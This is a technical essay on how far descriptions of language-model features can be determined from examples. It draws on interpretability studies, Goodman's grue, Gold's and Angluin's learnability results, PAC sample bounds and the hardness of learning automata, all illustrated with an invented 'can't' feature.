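Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an older language model, and recorded one value per sentence for each neuron in the final layer. They then looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly.

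In text from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In a sample of online novels, they described characters taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set suggests a clear description that fails on the other sets.

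The researchers then had two people look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

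Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in each are about different things. Sentences close together in that space tend to have similar meanings, so the ten most extreme will often resemble each other whatever direction is measured. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others; their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

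For 915 common tokens, the researchers also checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose, a test that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the top sentences. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would almost never produce agreement across four datasets, so some relations do hold in all of them, but most of those found in one dataset don't.

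Part of the illusion comes from a threshold that varies by dataset, because the top ten sentences are those with the highest values in their own dataset, however low those values are. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped only 38% of the time. Otherwise, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher values than all ten from the other, so a single threshold set between the two ranges would have counted only one set as activating. A fixed threshold would remove many of the conflicting descriptions, but not those where the ranges overlapped.

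The figure of 2.5 patterns isn't an estimate for SAE features, which are zero on most tokens and often have a clearer boundary between active and inactive. But the advice Bolukbasi and colleagues draw from it, to test a description on several datasets, takes little effort and applies equally well to SAE features.

### The argument that many questions have no unique answer

In a well-known 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The error disappeared once the analysis corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a deeper problem, which no such correction can fix:

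1. An explanation of a network is an inference from a limited record of its computations.
2. The task consists of a set of questions about the network with a weight for each (μ), a class of admissible explanations (ℰ), and a measure of error (D). The best explanation is the one in ℰ with the smallest average error, L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)], where q is a question drawn from μ.
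3. The task has a unique answer only if a single explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences that everybody has agreed to ignore.
4. In many common tasks, several incompatible explanations share the smallest error.
5. In those tasks, the evidence can't single out one explanation. The choice among them depends on details of the method, so researchers should report the whole set.

The first three steps are mostly definitions, and the argument depends on the fourth. The paper gives two reasons for that step. Many predictive models can fit the same data (underspecification), and a network can contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behavior (overdetermination). Much of the evidence is a survey of failures that other researchers have reported.

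In one of the paper's own experiments, simple classifiers learned to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal states. They beat guessing at every layer, but they weren't statistically distinguishable at any layer from classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. The result is a warning about false discoveries, but it isn't evidence for the fourth step because it doesn't involve two explanations that fit equally well.

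For feature descriptions, each question is whether a particular text activates the feature, and L(d) is the share of texts in the corpus that the description gets wrong. Descriptions 1 and 2 can't both have an error of zero on a corpus that contains "won't". The five texts in the example don't distinguish them, but more texts would. The fourth step still applies to descriptions that differ only outside the corpus, and to imperfect descriptions that make different mistakes equally often, such as one that is too broad on 3% of texts and one that is too narrow on 3%. The argument is therefore weaker for descriptions of when a feature activates than for claims about how a network works.

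*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a different remedy for each source of ties. Researchers can address underspecification by restricting the allowed explanations, for example to short descriptions. This leaves fewer ties but may also exclude the right answer. A sign of this is high error in even the best remaining candidate.

Against overdetermination, researchers can ask the network richer questions, usually by changing its internal values and observing what happens. The paper illustrates this with a tiny system. An input X, which is 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to 0:

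| Explanation | Output for every input | Output when A is forced to 1 and X = 0 | Output when B is forced to 1 and X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | correct | correct | wrong |
| B only | correct | wrong | correct |
| A and B | correct | correct | correct |

All three explanations fit the ordinary inputs equally well. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves A and B tied, and simplicity cannot break the tie because exchanging the two nodes changes nothing. The forced values leave only the third explanation, which the preference for small explanations had ruled out. For a feature description, the simplest richer test is whether a newly written text activates the feature.

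### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common such ties are, using networks small enough to search almost completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They asked which steps the network carries out, and where.

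The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that agreed with the units' activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one network.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could carry out their intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 minimal placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

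In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five increased the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of these networks had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts still left more than one.

All these explanations give the same output for every input and differ only on what happens inside the network. If XOR were a feature and the question were when it activates, they would all pick out the same inputs, so having thousands of them would be harmless. The study is therefore strong evidence against expecting a unique account of a mechanism, at least in small networks, but it doesn't show that descriptions of activating texts are equally ambiguous.

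It is also unclear how the number of explanations would change in a language model, which is much larger and computes many more functions. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer, at least up to about four functions. The problem isn't limited to XOR, since Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

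### Why one answer may not be necessary

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is good enough for a stated use, such as predicting or controlling what the network does. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions.

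This is a good reply for feature descriptions when the candidates agree on the texts that matter. A researcher who wants to find web pages that activate a feature can use any description with a low error on web pages, and can ignore what it implies about 500 repetitions of "can't". The reply doesn't help with descriptions 1 and 2, which disagree on ordinary sentences. It also justifies a description for only one use. A description that works on web pages may fail on computer code or on the model's own outputs, and the researcher would then have to choose again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view but adds that tests of usefulness need a comparison with random networks and an estimate of uncertainty.

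### Choosing the shortest description

When candidates fit equally well, a common rule is to choose the shortest. The difficulty is that length depends on the language:

| Language | The word "can't" | Any contraction in "n't" | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | `[:symbol can't:]` | `[:symbol n't:]` | "n't" |
| Python, with "can" and "'t" as separate tokens | check two tokens | check one token | "n't" |
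| Logic rules with one symbol per word | one rule | one rule for each contraction | "can't" |

The examples and the feature are the same in every row, but the preferred answer changes. Anyone can also change the answer deliberately by adding a symbol for contractions to the logic rules.

A standard result limits how much the choice of general programming language can change the length of the shortest program. A program in one language can run in another if a translator comes with it, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. For very long programs, this makes the choice of language almost irrelevant. But a translator is much longer than a ten-word description, so the limit is too loose to matter for feature labels.

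If the description language is chosen in advance, a short description is less likely than a long one to fit many examples by luck, because there are fewer short descriptions. This is a reason to trust a short description that fits, but it doesn't help to choose between two that are about equally short.

### Choosing the smallest extension

Another rule prefers the description that covers the fewest texts. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, derives it from probability theory and calls it the size principle. Suppose that *n* examples are random draws from the true extension, and that a hypothesis *h* covers |h| possible cases. The probability of drawing those examples is then

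p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if *h* covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Smaller hypotheses make the examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people saw numbers that a computer program accepts and judged which other numbers up to 100 it would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly chose powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four. That range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two, starting from 2, so the size principle favors powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A model that combined this principle with prior beliefs about plausible rules explained 91% of the variation in people's judgments. A version that gave no advantage to smaller hypotheses explained 74%, and one that always used the smallest hypothesis explained 47%.

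The same calculation applies to the "can't" feature. Suppose that one in ten contractions ending in "n't" is "can't". Three random activating texts would then all contain "can't" with probability 1 in 1,000 if the feature responded to every such contraction, and with certainty if it responded only to "can't". The three examples therefore favor description 1 over description 2 by 1,000 to 1. Even someone who initially considered description 2 fifty times as plausible should now prefer description 1 by 20 to 1.

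This argument fails if the explainer is given the strongest activations. The top three texts will almost certainly contain "can't" whether the feature responds only to "can't" or to every contraction in "n't" but most strongly to "can't". The examples are about equally probable either way, so the odds are about 1 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. An explainer that treats the top texts as a random draw will assign far too much probability to a narrow description.

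The calculation would be valid if the examples were drawn independently and at random from all activating texts. Ten copies of the same web page should therefore count as one example. The principle also doesn't apply to texts that somebody writes as a test. Those texts provide evidence by showing whether the feature responds as each description predicts. The presence of the word "can't" in a test text isn't evidence about the feature, because the tester chose to write it.

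Even with random draws, the size principle needs a limit on which descriptions are allowed. "A pronoun followed by can't" is narrower than "can't", and if half of all texts with "can't" fit it, the size principle favors it by 8 to 1 after three examples. A list of the three texts covers almost nothing else, so the principle would favor it over every useful description by a far larger margin. Tenenbaum avoids this by considering only 5,083 hypotheses, each either a familiar mathematical property or a range of consecutive numbers, and by giving some of them more weight in advance.

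### Grue, and why some bias is unavoidable

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that no amount of evidence can replace such limits. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

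A feature description can have the same form. For example, "the word can't in texts from the recorded corpus, and the word won't in all others" fits every recorded example of a feature that activates on "can't".

Such descriptions can't be ruled out just because they mention a particular time or corpus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t*, and green otherwise. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" mentions a time, since a thing is green if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before then. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or logic shows which words are suitable for predictions.

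A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. If the description language can express every subset of a finite collection of texts, then for any text the explainer hasn't seen, the sets consistent with the examples come in pairs that differ only in whether they include that text. Exactly half of the version space therefore covers the text, however many examples there are. Without a restriction on the language or a preference among descriptions, the examples support no prediction about unseen texts.

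Goodman's solution is to prefer the better entrenched word, the one that people have used more often in past predictions, counting their uses of other words with the same extension. People have long made predictions using "green" but not "grue". A language model trained on human writing probably has a similar preference, which would explain why explainers propose grammatical categories and topics instead of grue-like rules.

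That preference is useful, but a network's features need not conform to it. Neuronpedia's mistaken label for feature 24625 was negative contractions, a familiar category in English grammar and much better entrenched than "the 't that follows can".

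## How many examples are needed, and when no number is enough

New examples can only shrink the version space. How many does an explainer need before every remaining description is right, or nearly right? Learning theory has exact answers for idealized learners. Some proofs show whether a learner ever reaches the right rule, others how many random examples are enough, and others how long the search takes. How well these results apply to a real feature depends on whether the explainer gets its examples in the way the proof assumes.

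### Learning from activating texts alone

*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) explains a game that E. Mark Gold used in 1967 to describe learning. A teacher picks a set from a class of sets known to the learner, then reveals its members one at a time. The teacher can use any order and repeat members, but must eventually reveal every one. After each example, the learner guesses the set but never finds out whether the guess is right. For instance, after seeing 6, 18 and 60, a learner might guess the multiples of 6, then switch to the even numbers when 14 appears.

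The learner identifies the set in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of sets is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every set in the class, whatever order the teacher presents its members in. For a feature, the members are the texts that activate it, and the class consists of the sets of texts that fit each description in the description language.

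Gold proved that a class is not identifiable if it contains every finite set of strings and at least one infinite set. Regular expressions define such a class, because the union operator can list any finite set of strings and `.*` matches infinitely many. The proof leads from the opposite assumption to a contradiction:

1. Suppose that one learner identifies every set in the class. Let B be an infinite set in it, such as all texts that contain "can't".
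2. Some finite series of texts from B must lock the learner onto B, so that it keeps guessing B whatever other texts from B follow. Otherwise the teacher could always find more texts from B that change the guess. By inserting these while revealing all of B, the teacher could make the learner change its mind forever, and it would fail on B.
3. Let F be the set of texts in that series. F is finite, so it also belongs to the class.
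4. Suppose that the teacher picks F instead, presents the same series, and then repeats its first text forever. This reveals every member of F, as the rules require.
5. All these texts also belong to B, so the learner keeps guessing B. It therefore fails on F, which contradicts the first step.

More computing power would not help, since the argument holds however the learner calculates its guesses. Each learner fails on at least one set in the class, but an explainer may still succeed on some features. For example, a learner that always guesses exactly the texts it has seen will identify every finite set and no infinite one.

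### Which classes a learner can identify

The learner in the proof fails because its guess is too broad and no activating text can contradict it. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes allow a learner to avoid this mistake. A telltale for a set B is a finite subset T of B such that no set in the class contains T and lies strictly inside B. Angluin's theorem says that a class is identifiable exactly when every set in it has a telltale and a program can list the members of each telltale.

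The learner then goes through the sets in a fixed order and guesses the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale has already appeared. If this guess is wrong, the true set doesn't lie inside the guessed set, so some later example will fall outside the guessed set.

The class might contain only the six descriptions of the invented "can't" feature. "The dog won't bark" is then a telltale for description 2, any contraction in "n't", because no narrower description on the list covers that text. "The candles burn" is likewise a telltale for description 6, a word beginning with "can". Any finite list of descriptions with different extensions has telltales, so an explainer that considered only these six would eventually settle on the right one from activating texts alone.

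Allowing exceptions can make this impossible. Suppose the class contains the description "the word can't, except in this one text" for every possible text with "can't". A learner can identify all of these by guessing that the exception is the first such text, in some fixed order, that hasn't appeared yet. Adding the plain description "the word can't" makes the class unidentifiable. The plain description has no telltale, because any finite collection of texts leaves out some text with "can't", and the description with that text as its exception is narrower and still fits. Shafer sets the same problem with whole numbers as an exercise.

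Gold's game was partly a model of how children learn their first language, since they hear many correct sentences but few marked as incorrect. Some cognitive scientists have used the theorem to argue that some knowledge of language must be innate, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows. For explainers, the theorem implies that succeeding with activating texts alone requires either a restricted description language or information about how someone chose the texts.

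Non-activating texts remove the obstacle. Shafer points out that labeled examples fit into the same framework if each example is a pair, such as ("I won't go", no). A rule is then a set with one pair for every possible text. Two rules with different extensions label at least one text differently, so neither set of pairs contains the other. A learner can therefore guess the first rule on its list that fits the labels so far, and a counterexample will eventually rule out each wrong rule ahead of the right one. The list can be infinite, as long as a program can go through it and apply each rule.

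### What changes when texts have a maximum length

One objection is that Gold's theorem does not apply to real models, because a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens and so no feature can activate on infinitely many texts. An explainer could identify any feature by always guessing that the feature activates only on the activating texts seen so far. This guess would be right once the explainer had seen them all.

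The objection is correct, but this strategy is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 32 tokens. The strategy also predicts that no unseen text will activate the feature.

The length limit also doesn't help an explainer decide when it has seen enough examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with a case where the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner can identify either set by guessing "even length" until an odd-length string appears. But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough, because the teacher could present that many even-length strings whichever set is the true one.

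Descriptions 1 and 2 have the same relation to each other. If the feature responds to every contraction in "n't", a teacher could still present every possible text with "can't" before the first one with "won't". With a length limit, the theorem no longer applies and the wait is finite, but it is still far too long. Running "I won't go" through the model distinguishes the two descriptions immediately, whether or not the feature activates. So in practice it is still necessary to test texts that might not activate the feature. Random activating texts would also help, by the size principle, but the strongest activations would not.

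### Writing activating texts without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's goal from naming the set to producing a new member of it after each example. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the set and hasn't appeared among the examples. They proved that this is possible for every list of infinite sets, including lists that no learner can identify.

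One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples is a class of sequences of whole numbers with equal steps, such as 2, 5, 8 and so on. Some of these sequences continue forever only upward, and others continue forever in both directions. A learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely produce 11, 14 and 17, because every sequence in the class that contains 5 and 8 also contains them. But the learner may never find out whether the sequence also continues forever downward, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no learner can identify every sequence in this class.

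Their general method works on a numbered list of candidate sets:

1. After *t* examples, take the first *t* candidates and keep those that contain every example so far.
2. Of these, keep only the candidates that lie inside every consistent candidate earlier on the list. The sets that remain are nested, each inside the one before it.
3. Produce a new member of the last and narrowest set.

This works because the true set eventually stays among the nested sets. An earlier candidate can keep the true set out only if it lacks one of the true set's members, and the learner drops that candidate when the teacher reveals the missing member. From then on, the narrowest nested set is either the true set or part of it, so everything the learner produces is correct. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that using the first consistent candidate would fail, because that candidate may be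 too broad and no example would ever rule it out.

A learner that is always right may end up producing members of an increasingly narrow part of the true set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method must lose breadth in this way. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up that question.

The difference is extreme for the six "can't" descriptions. All six cover any sentence with a pronoun followed by "can't", so a system that writes only such sentences succeeds without seeing any examples. But no fixed number of activating texts guarantees that an explainer will pick the right description.

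In the theory, generating from a set is strictly easier than identifying it. A learner that has identified an infinite set can generate from it by listing its members and skipping the ones it has seen, but a learner that can generate may be unable to identify the set. With real features, a correct description may not be enough for generation, because somebody has to turn it into texts. The participants who read an accurate description about days of the week and wrote only "Monday" had the right rule, but their texts activated the feature weakly.

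The theorem also assumes that the true set is on the list and that nobody tells the learner whether its texts are correct. In practice, a feature may match no description on the list, and researchers can check each text by running the model, so the theorem doesn't predict how high generation scores will be. It does show that producing activating texts indefinitely without error is not evidence that a system has found the whole rule.

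### How many random examples are enough

Gold's teacher can be as unhelpful as the rules allow. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, the examples are instead random, and the learner may be wrong on a small share of texts. These two changes lead to definite numbers of examples.

Let *H* be a finite set of descriptions, one of which is right. Draw *m* texts independently at random from some source and record whether each one activates the feature. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of errors on texts from that source, and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse description. The bound takes three steps:

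1. A bad description, which is wrong on more than ε of the texts, gets one random text right with probability less than 1 − ε. It gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad descriptions, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* texts is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many texts, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent description in *H* is wrong on no more than ε of the texts. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the numbers are:

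| Description language | Descriptions | Random texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The six "can't" descriptions | 6 | 479 |
| A list of concepts | 1,000 | 991 |
| Logic rules with 20 symbols and up to four conditions | 390 million | about 2,280 |
| Any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ | about 9,510 |

A larger description language needs few extra texts because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the language's size. Rare features need many more. If a feature activates on one text in a thousand, the description "never activates" is wrong on only 0.1% of texts, so it meets a 1% error limit. Lowering the error limit ε to 0.01% rules out that description, but 1,000 concepts then require about 99,000 texts.

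Recording that many activations is easy, since the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used contain about 312,000 stretches of 32 tokens. Checking a program against all 99,000 texts takes little compute, but a language model would have to read about 3.2 million tokens to check each English description.

An explainer that writes free English doesn't choose from a fixed list, so |H| has no obvious value. Testing the finished description on held-out texts, which weren't used to write it, avoids this problem because the description then counts as a single candidate. If the description makes no mistakes on 300 random held-out texts, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

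By the same reasoning, a small detection test reveals little about a description of a rare feature. Suppose a feature activates on 0.1% of texts, and a description covers all of these and 1% of the others. Its precision on ordinary text is only about 9%, yet it has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 random non-activating texts, the number that Paulo and colleagues used. To show with 95% confidence that a description covering all the activating texts has a precision of at least 90%, we would need to test it on about 27,000 random non-activating texts and find no mistakes.

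### Error bounds for choosing a concept

The bound above assumes that some description fits perfectly, which is rarely true of real features. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drop this assumption in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study methods that choose from a finite list *C* of concepts by measuring how similar each one is to a neuron, which they define to include SAE features.

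Let s(c) be the true similarity of concept *c* to the feature over all inputs, and ŝ(c) its similarity on a random sample. Let r(δ) be a margin of error that holds for one concept with probability at least 1 − δ. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every c in C.

The proof allows each concept's estimate a δ/|C| chance of falling outside its margin, so the chance that any of them does is at most |C|·δ/|C| = δ. If none does, the concept with the highest measured similarity has a true similarity within 2r(δ/|C|) of the best on the list. The factor of 2 is needed because the chosen concept may be overestimated by up to r(δ/|C|) and the best one underestimated by the same amount.

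For five common measures, the margin has the form

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2M) ),

where *M* depends on the measure. The table applies this to 10,000 random texts, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, for a feature that activates on 5% of texts. AUROC, the second measure, is the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher feature value than a random text without it, and guessing gives 0.5. ρ is the share of texts that contain the concept.

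| Measure | M | Margin, concept in 10% of texts | Margin, concept in 0.1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all texts | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| AUROC | ρ(1 − ρ) times all texts | 0.077 | 0.73 |
| Precision of the concept as a description | texts with the concept | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| Recall of the concept as a description | activating texts | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | texts with the concept, activating texts, or both | at most 0.073 | about 0.10 |

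(Yan and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as its detector.)

With a margin of 0.73, even a measured AUROC of 1 would be compatible with guessing. The actual error may be much smaller, but this argument can't rule out a large one. Reducing the margin to 0.05 for a concept that appears in 0.1% of texts would take about 2.1 million random texts.

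The margin of error on accuracy is small for every concept, but accuracy is almost uninformative for a rare feature. If a feature activates on 0.1% of texts, the concept "never activates" is 99.9% accurate. A guarantee that the chosen concept's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best is then useless, because "never activates" already satisfies it.

Yan and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true similarities. For a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, accuracy converged fastest, while AUROC and the share of the concept's inputs that activate the neuron were much less stable than IoU. They suggest switching to another measure when AUROC converges slowly. That is reasonable, but fast convergence alone is a poor reason to choose a measure. The simulated neuron was active on 5% of inputs, and accuracy barely separated the concept (95.1%) from the explanation "never activates" (95%).

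In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues had a method choose the best of 1,000 concepts, and repeated this 1,000 times. The gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, as the theorem predicts. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many inputs. Most measures followed the same pattern on real neurons in an image classifier. The number of images could also change a neuron's label, which in one case varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

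All the experiments on real networks used images, and the theorem takes the concept labels as given. For text, a language model's mistakes in deciding whether a concept is present would add to the error.

Both this bound and the one for consistent descriptions assume random sampling, so neither applies to a list of a feature's strongest activations, however long the list is. Random draws from all activating texts give a valid estimate of recall, and random draws from the other texts estimate how often a description wrongly covers a text that doesn't activate the feature. A detection test built from both kinds of draw can therefore use these formulas, with the size of each group in place of *M*.

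### Several candidate concepts instead of one

A single label hides how much it depends on the sample. Yan and colleagues therefore resample the inputs to produce a set of candidate concepts:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, with repetition allowed. Do this 100 times.
2. Choose the best concept for each sample.
3. Starting with the most frequent concept, add concepts to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 choices.

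They tried this with NetDissect, the method that Mu and Andreas built on, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on both images and text. NetDissect's most frequent concept came up in 91% of the runs on average for one network, but only 28% for another. CLIP-Dissect's averages ranged from 51% to 67% across three networks. The extra runs take little time because they reuse the recorded activations. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 of them added only about 30% to the running time.

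The result is a useful measure of how much a label depends on the sample, but the guarantee is less convincing. Yan and colleagues use *p*, the chance that a single run picks a wrong concept, to derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right one. The appendix swaps *p* and 1 − *p* relative to the formula in the main text. The proof also assumes the runs are independent, although they all draw on the same original inputs. If none of those inputs contains "won't", no amount of resampling will show whether the feature responds to it.

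The guarantee also requires the right concept to score higher than every other concept by a fixed margin. If the score is accuracy and the feature is active on 0.1% of texts, no concept can score more than 0.001 above "never activates". With a margin of 0.001, the bound requires about 21 million texts to bring *p* down to 5%.

### When the search itself is too hard

Even if the examples determine a good description, finding it can take too long. The best-studied case is the deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine like those that MIPS extracts from networks. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in a designated accepting state. Such automata accept exactly the sets of strings that regular expressions can describe.

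It is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most *k* states accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). The usual reference is a 1978 paper by Gold, but Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found that Gold's proof concerns a different kind of machine, which sometimes needs fewer states, and that two later adaptations contain errors. They gave a correct proof for strings made of two symbols.

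*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) gives a short argument that applies to larger alphabets. It uses graph coloring, an NP-complete problem in which some points are joined by lines and joined points must have different colors. For each line between points *i* and *j*, the examples include a positive string that starts with *i* and a negative string that starts with *j*, both ending with the same symbol, which names the line. An automaton in the same state after *i* and after *j* would have to treat both strings alike, so joined points need different states, and the states act as colors. With a few more examples, an automaton with K + 1 states fits all the examples exactly when K colors are enough.

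Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete even if the examples are all the prefixes of a single binary string, with a label for each prefix. A feature's values on one text provide similar examples, because in a model that reads from left to right, the value at each token depends only on the text up to that point and so labels that prefix. Having a value for every token therefore doesn't make the general problem easy.

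Finding an automaton close in size to the smallest is also hard. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) proves that, for examples with *n* symbols in total, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where nᵉ states are enough from cases that need at least n¹⁻ᵉ, for any small positive constant *e*. An automaton that stores the examples needs at most about *n* states, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can't guarantee anything much better than a list of the examples.

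The same paper shows that no fast algorithm can learn automata in the PAC model if it must output an automaton, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant had already proved a stronger result from stronger assumptions. They showed that a fast learner for automata could break RSA encryption and factor certain large numbers, even if it output some other kind of program that runs quickly. Letting the learner output Python instead of an automaton would therefore not avoid the problem. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that similar assumptions rule out fast learning for some richer classes, such as unions of several automata, even when the learner can choose strings to test.

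Another common assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for *n* variables that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that the time required to solve it grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a computer-checked proof.

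Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported. For example, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues) assumed a version for randomized algorithms to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn certain formulas made of AND and OR. The new algorithms refute that version too, because a randomized algorithm need not use any randomness. The conclusion about learning may still be true, but it needs a new proof.

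The results about automata don't depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They assume that P ≠ NP, that NP problems have no fast randomized algorithms, or that certain cryptographic problems are hard, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are not fast enough to refute any of these. The new algorithms don't speed up practical searches either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

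All these hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use examples built to encode a coloring problem or a cipher. Nobody has shown that features of language models produce such examples. Many natural problems are much easier than the worst case, since AlphaRegex and GPT-5 usually found a regex that fitted the examples. But these successes don't guarantee that a search will find one for the next feature.

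A search that misses the short description also requires more examples. There are at most k²ᵏ · 2ᵏ automata with *k* states and two symbols, because each state either accepts or doesn't and has two arrows, each of which can lead to any state. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the finite-class bound requires about 5,600 random texts for automata with 10 states and about 99,000 for automata with 100. If a 10-state automaton fits but the search returns one with 100 states, the same guarantee requires almost 18 times as many texts.

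## Choosing the most informative next example

The numbers so far are for a learner that doesn't choose its texts. But anyone with access to the model can write a text, run it, and see whether the feature activates. Learning theorists call this a membership query because it shows whether the text belongs to the set of activating texts. A well-chosen query can rule out an explanation of the feature that thousands of random texts would not.

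An equivalence query is more powerful than a membership query. The learner proposes a description and asks whether it is right on all texts. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a text on which the description wrongly predicts the feature's activation. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares membership queries, equivalence queries and four other kinds. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a language model's feature, because that would mean checking every possible text. In practice, software searches for a counterexample and provisionally accepts the description if it finds none.

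### Three tests for six descriptions

The six descriptions of the invented "can't" feature all fit the original five texts. They make these predictions about four new ones:

| Description | "He can't swim" | "Rosa won't leave" | "She cannot go" | "Anna's dog can't bark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the word "can't" | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2. contraction in "n't" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3. negated auxiliary | yes | yes | yes | yes |
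| 4. apostrophe | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5. pronoun, then contracted verb | yes | no | no | no |
| 6. word beginning with "can" | yes | no | yes | yes |

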